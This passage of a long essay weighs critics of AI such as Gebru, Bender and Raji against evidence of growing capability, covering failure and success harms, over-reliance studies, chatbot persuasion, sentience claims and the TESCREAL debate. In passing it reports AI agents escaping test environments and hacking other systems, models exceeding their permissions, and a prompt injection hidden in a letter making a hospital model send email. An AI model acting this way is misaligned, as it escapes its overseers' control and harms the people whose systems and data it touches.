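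In November Gebru told Duran that when she says "magical machine gods don't exist", reporters ask how she knows, and she answers that she is not the person to ask. That is fair, since anyone who claims to have built a superintelligence should have to prove it. But she also calls products already on sale "faulty" and "unreliable", and she should have to support those claims. On the 2026 figures, both words fit small models and work with pictures quite well. They fit the strongest models much less well on text, where the top nine answered 83% to 97% of question groups correctly all sixteen times.

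### Forecasts by optimists

AI enthusiasts have made worse forecasts than any in the 2021 paper. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they could not reliably recognise a spoken sentence, and much physical work is still beyond them.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would obviously be better within five years. Hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists well after 2021, and following his advice would have worsened a shortage of doctors. Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He had been thinking only of reading images, but radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures.

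Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would "for sure" have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small paid service in one city, Austin, in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

These misses are a good reason to distrust a confident date, especially from someone who is raising money, but not to doubt a result that already exists. A critic who had learned from them to expect disappointment would have been badly wrong about FrontierMath. Simon, Hinton and Musk each named a year, so anyone could later check their forecasts. Bender and colleagues named none, which is partly why four of their seven forecasts are still undecided.

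## Which criticisms change when systems get more capable

Some criticisms of AI become weaker as models improve, others become stronger, and a few don't change. Which of these happens depends mostly on how the harm comes about.

| Kind of harm | Source of the harm | Example | Effect of a more capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production harm | Making the system | A developer uses people's writing without asking | None, unless the extra capability took more energy, data or labour |
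| Failure harm | The system does not work as claimed | Software mistakes an innocent person for a suspect | Fewer mistakes per use, though wider use can raise the total |
| Success harm | The system does work | Police identify everyone at a protest | Usually grows |

Greater capability affects criticisms of face recognition in different ways. If a developer collected the training photographs without consent, improving the system's accuracy does not change that. In April 2019 a face recognition system misidentified Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University, as a suspect in the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini, the police later issued a statement about the error, but Majeed still received death threats. A more accurate system would have spared her this, but it would also have been better at tracking people.

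A criticism can depend on what a system does now or on what later systems will do. A good test of software that misidentifies people is enough to support advising a city to stop using it. That advice can be right when it is given, even if the software improves a month later and the advice has to change. But the claim that cities must never use such software, because it will always misidentify people, is a forecast that next year's version may prove wrong.

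### Products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that policymakers should ask whether an AI product works before they ask whether it is ethical. They started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, compiled largely by journalists, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. The causes ranged from careless engineering to false claims by the seller. The collection shows the many ways products can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do, because people rarely report the cases that go well.

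One of their cases is MiDAS, a program that Michigan used to look for fraud in unemployment benefits. It produced more than 20,000 false accusations. Brian Russell, who had two young children, had to file for bankruptcy after one of them, and the state took two years to clear him.

Another case began in 2014, when the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain were cheating on English tests by having other people sit them. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for more cheating. Of 58,459 tests, it classed 58% as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable", which left only 3% free of suspicion. The Home Office started cancelling visas even though it had no one who could check these results. Experts later disagreed about the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, only some of them by disproving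 the charge of cheating.

Better voice recognition would have reduced the number of false accusations. But even if only 1% of the "invalid" results had been wrong, that would have been about 340 tests, and the students who took them would still have faced officials who couldn't judge the evidence. Improving the software can therefore answer criticism of its accuracy, but not criticism of the Home Office.

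"If a product works, we can weigh its costs and benefits," Raji and colleagues write. If it doesn't, in their view, it should not be on the market and there is nothing to weigh. A product's failure is also easier to challenge in court or before a regulator. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading product claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Gebru also looks to existing law when she complains, on Democracy Now!, that technology leaders are lobbying to avoid being "liable through existing laws". This legal argument gets weaker as products improve, because a regulator who can easily stop the sale of a broken product may have much less power over one that does what its maker promised.

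Better engineering cannot fix some failures. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would predict whether someone was a criminal from a photograph of their face. Raji and colleagues call such a task conceptually impossible, because nothing in a face indicates criminality, so no future model could do it. They also think it practically impossible to predict crime from police records, since those records reflect where officers patrol and which victims come forward. They add that accurate data on crime "does not and will never exist". That last claim is also a forecast, but about record-keeping rather than AI.

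Raji and colleagues also criticise other critics for believing the advertising. They use the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates what a technology can do in order to warn against it. Their example is criticism of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose personality profiles of voters turned out to be hardly better than chance. Writing about the products of 2022, they call the fear of an AI system too intelligent for people to control "extremely premature", because a system has to work at all before it can become too capable.

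### Products that do work

A company can answer a complaint about its software's errors by releasing a new version. Gebru notes in *Race and Gender* that Microsoft and IBM did this less than six months after *Gender Shades* exposed errors in theirs. She had other complaints that a new version would not answer. In June 2020, while still at Google, she told Shira Ovide of *The New York Times* in an interview published as *A case for banning facial recognition* that she had realised "even perfect facial recognition can be misused". She gave the example of Baltimore, where police identified people protesting over the death of Freddie Gray by matching pictures of them to social media profiles.

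The Algorithmic Justice League holds that the risks of face surveillance "increase as the technology becomes more accurate". For example, if software that missed half the faces in a crowd of protesters improves until it misses none, the other half lose their anonymity too, and people who would have come to the next protest may stay at home. Gebru cites a 2016 report that half of American adults were already in a face database that the police could search.

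Some tools cause one kind of harm when they are inaccurate and another when they are accurate. In *Race and Gender*, Gebru argues that software for recognising gender can do damage "no matter how 'accurate'" it is. Software that gets a transgender person's gender wrong insults them, and software that works out something they had kept private may expose them in public. Improving accuracy may reduce the first harm but increase the second, so her objection still applies, but for a different reason.

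Governments have more reason to want a surveillance tool that works. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the Trump administration declared Anthropic a threat to the national supply chain in February 2026 and barred it from government contracts. The company had refused to let the government use its model for domestic surveillance or certain autonomous weapons. The government would have had little reason to pursue the dispute if the model couldn't read large numbers of messages and records.

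Job loss also tends to grow as AI gets better. An employer who replaces a translator with poor software harms the customers too, and may eventually have to hire the translator back. If the software is good, the employer has little reason to rehire, and the translator's loss is permanent. Estimating how many people will lose jobs this way requires a forecast, and economists disagree even about how many jobs AI has eliminated so far. Whether someone who loses a job this way should get a share of what the employer saves is a question of fairness, and the answer doesn't depend on how many others lose theirs.

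Security incidents are harder to classify. The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The incidents were failures for the companies, since the agents did something their developers had not intended. But breaking in took skill, and a weaker agent in an equally insecure test environment would have done less damage. More capable agents make such incidents worse unless developers improve their controls at least as fast. The incidents fall well short of the loss of control that Raji and colleagues thought it premature to worry about, but they show how quickly a fair description of 2022's products went out of date.

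Gebru responds to talk of runaway models by focusing on responsibility. The Paper's *Interview with Gebru, co-author of "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026), published in Chinese that October, is headlined with a call not to let "loss of control" become an excuse for companies to escape liability. A company that runs an agent can compensate the people the agent harms whether it was clever or merely badly supervised, so her demand stays the same as agents improve, though the sums involved could become much larger.

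### Fluent text without an author

Much of the 2021 paper's section on harms is about output that reads well, and less of it is about bad output than its title suggests. People normally assume that someone is responsible for a piece of writing and can be asked to justify it. Bender and colleagues warn that synthetic text can become part of a conversation even though nobody is accountable for it. More convincing text makes this problem worse because readers have less reason to ask who wrote it.

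Their example of translation is the Palestinian man whose "good morning" Facebook's software turned into "attack them". Bad machine translation used to look bad, with garbled grammar that put readers on guard. Bender and colleagues point out that fluent translation removes this warning, and that a large model could remove it across whole pages, where the surrounding text might otherwise give the mistake away. The number of mistakes that do harm depends on several things at once:

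undetected errors = number of uses × error rate × share of errors that readers miss

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose a program translates 1,000 posts and gets 10% of them wrong, and readers miss 30% of the errors, leaving 30 undetected. A better program gets only 2% wrong, but its sentences are so smooth that readers miss 90% of the errors, leaving 18. If people then trust the better program enough to use it three times as often, the number rises to 54. These figures are invented, and with others the better program would leave fewer undetected errors.

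Experiments can test whether readers stop checking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so anyone who followed its advice would almost always be mistaken.

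In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined only 6% of the time. In the experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. When people earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they were still right only about half as often as people paid the same way without AI. When the advice appeared on screen automatically, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%.

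Although they were not measuring how good AI is, Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on some of the leading models of the time. The models often answered correctly, but all of them failed on the hardest question. A better model would therefore have prevented many of the mistakes, but people would still have found it hard to notice the ones that remained.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same weakness on 122 questions the model was unsure about. People who saw the model's two best guesses adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers also tried giving people parts of the problem to solve without showing them the model's answer, and this did not produce the same pattern. So product design can reduce over-reliance without any change in the model.

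*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) comes closest to the situation of someone using a steadily improving product. Participants answered questions about videos with an assistant that worked properly for two rounds. In the third round, the researchers secretly replaced it for some of them with one that gave wrong answers. Among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to about 20%. These studies make it plausible that a more reliable assistant's rare mistakes are harder to catch, but they don't prove that over-reliance grows with capability, because none of them compared a weak model with a strong one. Gebru made a similar point to Ovide about people overruling their own judgement when software reports 99% confidence.

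### Extremist text and persuasion

Bender and colleagues also describe how people might deliberately misuse a language model. They cite Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who got GPT-3 to write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such text so that potential recruits would think they had found many like-minded people. The group only needs text that is convincing and cheap to produce, whether or not it is true or the model understands it. GPT-3 was already good enough for that in 2020.

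Evidence on persuasion has changed since Raji and colleagues complained of criti-hype. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants, using seven models instructed to persuade people. None of the models refused. In the first experiment, some participants watched a campaign video of up to a minute in favour of lower college fees for illegal immigrants, while others discussed the subject with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video in an earlier study.

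The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because a typical conversation lasted seven turns and the chatbot wrote about 600 words, so participants who talked to one spent more effort on the subject. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards. Still, an earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to recent gains in general capability.

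*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. It measured how far each conversation moved people on a 100-point scale of agreement.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
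| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions mattered more than size. Among models that companies had each trained their own way, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. When they had a small model choose its replies by predicted persuasiveness, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Many people could run a model that small on a laptop. This goes against the 2021 paper's emphasis on size, since a small model can be persuasive and a group with little money can run one.

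In the same experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that progress will reduce failure harm and persuasion harm together. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. Chatbots have become good persuaders, mainly by supplying a lot of apparent facts. Using information about individual voters to tailor the message still adds very little, which fits what Raji and colleagues had said about Cambridge Analytica.

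None of these experiments tried to recruit anyone to an extremist group, which must be harder than changing an opinion on college fees. But they support the general warning about fluent text on demand with present evidence rather than a forecast.

### A mind behind the words

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told *The Washington Post*. Google put him on leave and later fired him. Gebru and Mitchell replied in the same newspaper that their paper had predicted this (*We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, 2022). They wrote that people attribute an intention to anything that talks like a person, and that fluent output can therefore lead people to perceive a mind where there is only "pattern matching and string prediction".

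Gebru had other worries about models that seem intelligent. She cites a study in which researchers asked GPT-3 to continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a", and 66 of 100 continuations involved violence. A reader who takes the model for a thinking being may give such output too much weight. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said the company's chatbot was sentient, would have agreed with part of this. Fortune (2022) reports that after his dismissal he cared less about convincing the public that the chatbot was sentient than about warning them that it was prejudiced against some races and religions.

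If more capable models are more convincing in conversation, more people should conclude, as Lemoine did, that a model is sentient. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in May 2026 that Claude might be conscious. His case is striking because he is a famous sceptic about religion and didn't work for the company that made the model, but two well-known men don't show how common the belief is. Gebru told The Guardian (2026) that a model's sophistication "doesn't mean consciousness or understanding or anything like that".

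Gebru is right that the ability to write well doesn't prove that a system is conscious. It doesn't disprove it either, so the charge that Lemoine and Dawkins were fooled depends on a view of what these systems are. Gebru and Mitchell's best argument doesn't depend on such a view. They object that calling a product sentient makes its wrongdoing look like the act of an independent being, when a company built it and made the decisions. Employers often have to answer for harm their employees do at work, even though employees are sentient. Likewise, if a chatbot turned out to have a mind, the company selling its services could not use that as an excuse.

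Bender and colleagues end their paper by calling work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". The danger comes from imitation, so it grows as the imitation improves. Someone who thought in 2021 that chatbots would remain useless would have had little reason to draw that line.

### A benefits office with a better model

Most real systems cause more than one kind of harm, so improvement can change the balance more than once. Suppose a government agency uses AI to decide 100,000 claims for benefits. Each correct decision is worth 5 units to the public and each wrong one costs 50, because a family that wrongly loses its income suffers far more than the agency saves by deciding quickly. Building the system does 300,000 units of harm through energy use, data and labour. The balance is:

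*N* × [(1 − *e*) × 5 − *e* × 50] − *P* − *S*

where *N* is the number of claims, *e* the share of wrong decisions, *P* the production harm and *S* any harm from surveillance. All the numbers are invented.

| System | Gain from correct decisions | Loss from wrong decisions | Production harm | Surveillance harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% errors | 450,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0 | −350,000 |
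| 1% errors | 495,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 | 0 | +145,000 |
| 1% errors, also used to monitor claimants | 495,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | −55,000 |

The agency should not use the system at a 10% error rate, but it should at 1% if the balance of benefit and harm is all that matters. The balance becomes positive when the error rate falls below about 3.6%. But a system good enough to decide claims may also be good enough to monitor claimants by comparing their bank records, messages and movements. If the agency uses it that way and does 200,000 units of harm, the balance is negative again. Reducing errors further wouldn't make it positive, because even a system that made no mistakes would only break even.

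The harm done in producing the system is the same in every row, but the verdict on whether the agency should have built it changes. A critic can measure that harm, and complain about it on behalf of the people who suffer it, without knowing how well the system works. But the critic also needs to know what the system is good for before concluding that the agency should not have built it.

The example also separates present capability from forecasts. An official who has tested the system and found 10% errors can reject it today without forecasting next year's error rate. If the seller promises that errors will soon fall to 1% and wants a contract now, the official has to judge the promise. If errors will either fall to 1% or stay at 10%, signing has a positive balance on average only when the chance of improvement is above about 71%. The official could avoid the gamble by making the seller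 prove the lower rate first, which is usually better than forecasting it. If the agency is going to monitor claimants, the balance is negative at both error rates, so the forecast doesn't matter.

The total also doesn't show who is harmed. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 people still get a wrong decision, and some of them may end up like Brian Russell. In the table, the 99,000 small gains outweigh their losses, but those gains don't help someone who has lost a home. Many people would insist on a quick appeal to a human official, whatever the total.

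### Consent and very large benefits

Now suppose the agency trained its system on claimants' medical records without asking them. Someone may hold that using a person's medical records without permission is wrong, however much it benefits others. This is an absolute constraint, so it rules out the system in every row of the table, and would do so even if the system made no errors. Unlike verdicts that come from adding up gains and losses, this one doesn't change as the system gets more capable.

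If the critic instead treats the lack of consent as one more harm, say of 100,000 units, the better system without surveillance still comes out 45,000 units ahead. A critic who says "they took our data without asking" may hold either position, and it becomes clear which only when someone offers a large enough benefit in return.

A defender of AI can argue that large enough benefits override an ethical objection. Suppose a hospital could train a model on patient records taken without consent. Many people would say the hospital must ask first if the model would save one life a year, but many of them would drop the objection if it would save a million. They hold a view philosophers call threshold deontology, in which rights hold against ordinary gains but yield when enough is at stake. Anyone who accepts this view needs to know whether the benefits of AI reach the threshold, which for future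 systems requires a forecast of capability.

This objection succeeds against most of the criticism in this debate, because few of the critics claim that their constraints are absolute. Bender and colleagues ask researchers to "consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks". When Ovide asked Gebru whether the police could ever use face recognition responsibly, she answered, "It should be banned at the moment. I don't know about the future." A New York Times opinion article in favour of a ban went a little further. It left open that something might one day justify lifting the ban, then added, "But we doubt it", which is a forecast, even if a reasonable one.

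But however large a benefit is, only the part that depends on violating a right counts toward justifying the violation. If asking claimants for permission would reduce the agency's gain by 60,000 units and leave the system just as accurate, the agency would still be 85,000 units ahead, so it has no excuse for not asking. Similarly, the developer of a model that might cure diseases would have to show that it could not have obtained enough data by asking or paying for it. The promise of a cure has no bearing on that question, which is about how developers get their data.

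A critic can accept that a large enough benefit could justify setting rights aside and still demand strong evidence, from tests of real systems, that the benefit will be that large. If a prediction of enormous benefit were enough, rights would protect people least against the developers who made the boldest predictions, and developers have the most reason to exaggerate their own forecasts. A critic who demands this evidence has to accept it if it arrives.

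Even above the threshold, people whose rights were overridden are still owed something. A government may be right to demolish a house to stop a fire from spreading, but it should still compensate the owner. Similarly, if a hospital trains a life-saving model on patients' records without their consent, the patients could fairly ask for an explanation, payment or a say in how the hospital uses it. Large benefits may justify building the model over the patients' objections, but they don't cancel these claims, and they give the hospital more means to meet them.

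## Gebru's case against building artificial general intelligence

AI companies tie their largest promises to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Gebru thinks they should stop trying to build one. She gave her reasons in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, which she wrote with Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction. Her institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI (DAIR, *The TESCREAL Bundle*).

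The paper makes a historical argument and an engineering argument. The historical argument is that the pursuit of AGI descends from movements with roots in eugenics and keeps some of their aims. The engineering argument is that nobody can specify or test a system meant to do any task, so nobody can make it safe. Someone can reject the historical argument entirely and still accept the engineering argument, although most of the public dispute has been about the history.

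### Seven movements

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper, dates and describes them roughly as follows:

| Movement | When it took shape | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Word 1957, movement late 1980s | People should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind |
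| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | AI that improves itself will soon overtake people and transform history |
| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important subjects to reason about |
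| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Effects on the far future matter more than almost anything happening today |

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres said that the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save words. Whenever the two mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, worked closely with the leading cosmist and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford had also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

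Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and published *A Cosmist Manifesto* three years later. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts his prediction in the manifesto that AGI would let people upload their minds and live indefinitely. Gebru told Torres that she had expected a loose connection between AGI and such ideas and was surprised to find a direct one. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for the 2007 book, later co-founded DeepMind, which Google then bought.

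People and funds connected to the movements also paid for much of the early work:

| Organisation | Money |
|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | More than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel |
| DeepMind | Early investment from Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn |
| OpenAI | A $1 billion pledge from Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others, and $30 million from the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy |
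| Anthropic | $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, out of a first-year total of $704 million |

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, the web forum where rationalism began. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Altman has called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

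All this is good evidence that members of these movements helped to start the leading AI companies, but weaker evidence about why the race continues. By 2023 Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had reached a reported $10 billion, ten times the founding pledge, and a software company can make such an investment for profit without wanting to create posthumans. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a more commercial history, in which companies such as OpenAI revived interest in AGI in the 2010s and later made the term central to their marketing. Globaia's guide also acknowledges that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies.

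### From eugenics to AGI

Eugenics was a project to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. From 1909 to 1979, California sterilised people it considered unfit. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959.

Torres calls this the first wave of eugenics and dates a second wave from the 1970s, when genetic engineering made it possible to imagine changing individuals directly instead of steering reproduction over generations. Transhumanists then asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human. In Goertzel's version, AGI helps people become posthuman and is also a kind of successor to them. Some philosophers call the second wave "liberal eugenics" because individuals, rather than the state, would choose their enhancements.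 Torres thinks it would still restrict people's freedom.

Gebru and Torres also find the old habit of ranking people by intelligence in the newer movements. In 1996 leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, has described an internal scoring system that subtracted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only to those above 120. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further and argues that the movements still rely on eugenicists' ideas of intelligence and that the humanity they promise to liberate does not really include Black people.

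An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Galton also devised correlation, which researchers now use to look for racial bias in software. Whether anyone can build AGI, and whether it would be dangerous, depends on facts about computers, not on Huxley's presidency.

The historical argument is stronger as a criticism of what people want from AGI. An aim can be objectionable wherever it came from, and its history can help a reader recognise it. But this criticism needs evidence about the aims people have now. A thirty-year-old mailing list is weak evidence of them, and Cremer's scoring system was for judging people, not for designing AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its performance at economically valuable work, with no reference to heredity. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post by a longtermist, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but accepts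 that some of the movement's proposals could make inequality worse. Compulsory sterilisation is very different from a treatment that someone chooses, but both rest on the belief that some human traits are better than others and worth engineering, and Gebru and Torres fairly ask who would decide which ones.

The ambition to build a machine that thinks like a person also has another source. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field of AI already aimed at "the most advanced human thought activities", two years before Huxley's essay and half a century before Goertzel's book. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address that omission.

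### Allies who want opposite things

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made the best-known objection to the grouping in their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argued that the acronym joins conflicting philosophies, and that each has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and he and Sennesh were defending their own futurism, as they did again in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), itself a critical study of talk about AGI, similarly warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

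In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan concedes more to the label. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he thinks AGI would kill everyone, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people who delay AI are to blame for deaths among the sick and starving. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan writes that the acronym can help an outsider see such similarities, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats have a lot in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

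Torres regards the quarrel as a family dispute between people who want the same distant future. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to allow a larger training run needs to know whether its adviser wants to stop AI or speed it up, and the label applies to both kinds of adviser. The label is better at describing a network of people who knew, read and funded one another than at describing what any one of them believes.

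The most important belief in the dispute concerns future people. By Bostrom's estimate, as Torres explains it, the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ of them. Suppose some project reduces the chance of human extinction by one part in 10⁴⁸. The expected gain is

10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁸ = 10¹⁰ lives

which is more than the number of people now alive. On this arithmetic the 1.3 billion people whom Torres counts as living in poverty hardly matter, and AGI matters more than anything, because it could either secure that future or destroy it.

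Brennan replies that longtermists treat such calculations as paradoxes to solve, not as instructions, and that the people who work on AI risk expect very powerful systems well before 2100. If they are right, their case doesn't depend on counting people who haven't been born, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about the facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

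That is mostly right, but a story Gebru told Duran suggests philosophy plays a small part. In 2015 she asked Musk why he worried about AI and not about climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, and AI could. The difference between killing most people and killing everyone matters that much only to someone who cares a great deal about the generations who would otherwise follow. Torres also cares about future generations, and rejects only the duty to create as many people as possible.

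The historical argument is also weaker against people who came to worry about AGI from outside the bundle. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern neural networks, had not belonged to it. She attributed Bengio's change of mind to his talks with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and connected Hinton's to a former student who co-founded OpenAI. She may be right about how they were persuaded, but to show that they are wrong she would have to answer their reasons. Their reputations don't prove them right either, since Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong.

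People can worry about the long term without accepting the rest of the bundle. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present harms, writes in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously. But it finds gaps in longtermism and effective altruism, and objects to the outsized attention AGI gets when existing models already need governing.

### A machine with no stated job

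The engineering argument starts from the same idea as Gebru's datasheets, that makers should state what their product is for. Her argument about AGI runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can show that a system is safe only for stated uses under stated conditions.
2. A system that is supposed to do any task in any setting has no stated uses or conditions.
3. So nobody can show that such a system is safe.
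4. Bounded systems, which engineers can specify and test, can do the jobs people need done.
5. So developers should build bounded systems and stop trying to build AGI.

The last step also assumes that nobody should release a system without evidence that it is safe, a rule Gebru wants for technology companies in general.

Globaia gives detecting a crop disease as an example of a bounded job. Suppose a team builds an app for cassava farmers. The team can specify that the farmer must photograph one leaf in daylight, that the app will name one of four diseases or none, and that it does not work on other crops. The team can then test the app on leaves from the farms where people will use it. To take invented figures, if the app gets 60 of 3,000 leaves wrong, its error rate is 2%, and allowing for chance the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%. Ordinary statistics can give this estimate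 because the leaves are a fair sample of those that farmers will photograph.

The paper's example of an unbounded system is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematics problems "and more". The phrase "and more" sets no limit on the tasks, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them for testing. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

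Galactica is an imperfect example because it was a poor model as well as an unbounded one, and we can't tell which fault caused its failure. In the same year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which has an even vaguer purpose, and it gained 100 million users in two months. This suggests that a general system can fail in small ways without its maker having to withdraw it, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT was safe.

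The premise that AGI has no stated uses also depends on the definition of AGI. The textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", and no test could cover every environment. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". That covers a vast range of work, but it can be broken down into a list of jobs, and a tester could at least begin to work through them.

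### Testing one use at a time

A defender of general models can accept that nobody can test a model for everything, but argue that users only need to test it on the task they give it. A hospital that wants software to summarise discharge letters can have a general model summarise 3,000 of its own letters and ask doctors to count the mistakes. The statistics are the same as for the leaves. People are general-purpose too, and society examines surgeons on surgery and drivers on driving rather than certifying anyone as safe for everything.

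This is a good answer for a hospital with one task in mind, but not for a public chatbot, where users choose the task and the company finds out afterwards. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. An examiner can judge a driver on one short route because someone who parks well in one street will almost certainly park well in the next. AI models' abilities are much less even. The same generation of models that produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis still misread simple pictures, so a model's success at one task is weaker evidence that it can do similar ones.

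A general model also keeps its other abilities while it does the job the hospital tested. If the hospital has connected its letter-summarising model to the mail system, an instruction hidden in a letter might cause the model to send an email, which the cassava app cannot do whatever anyone shows it. The hospital's 3,000 test letters would reveal this weakness only if some of them contained such instructions. Developers can test for a particular danger instead of a particular use, as OpenAI did when it measured how often its models exceeded their permissions. But like the audits of training data, such tests find only the dangers that someone thought to look for.

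People can sometimes restrict which of a model's outputs they accept instead of restricting the model itself, as when mathematicians use a separate program to check a proof the model wrote. This works wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It doesn't work for a chatbot giving advice on grief, or for an agent whose mistakes do harm before anyone can check them.

The engineering argument is therefore a strong case against selling a general system as safe for any purpose, and a good case for requiring companies to show that they have tested such a system for each use they put it to. Its conclusion that general systems should not be built at all also depends on the premise that bounded tools can do the jobs people need done, and Gebru and Torres would have to argue for that job by job.

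### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue against AGI without relying on its history or its dangers. They argue that treating AGI as the goal makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. The sixteen authors include Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and two researchers at Google, whose DeepMind laboratory has published "Levels of AGI".

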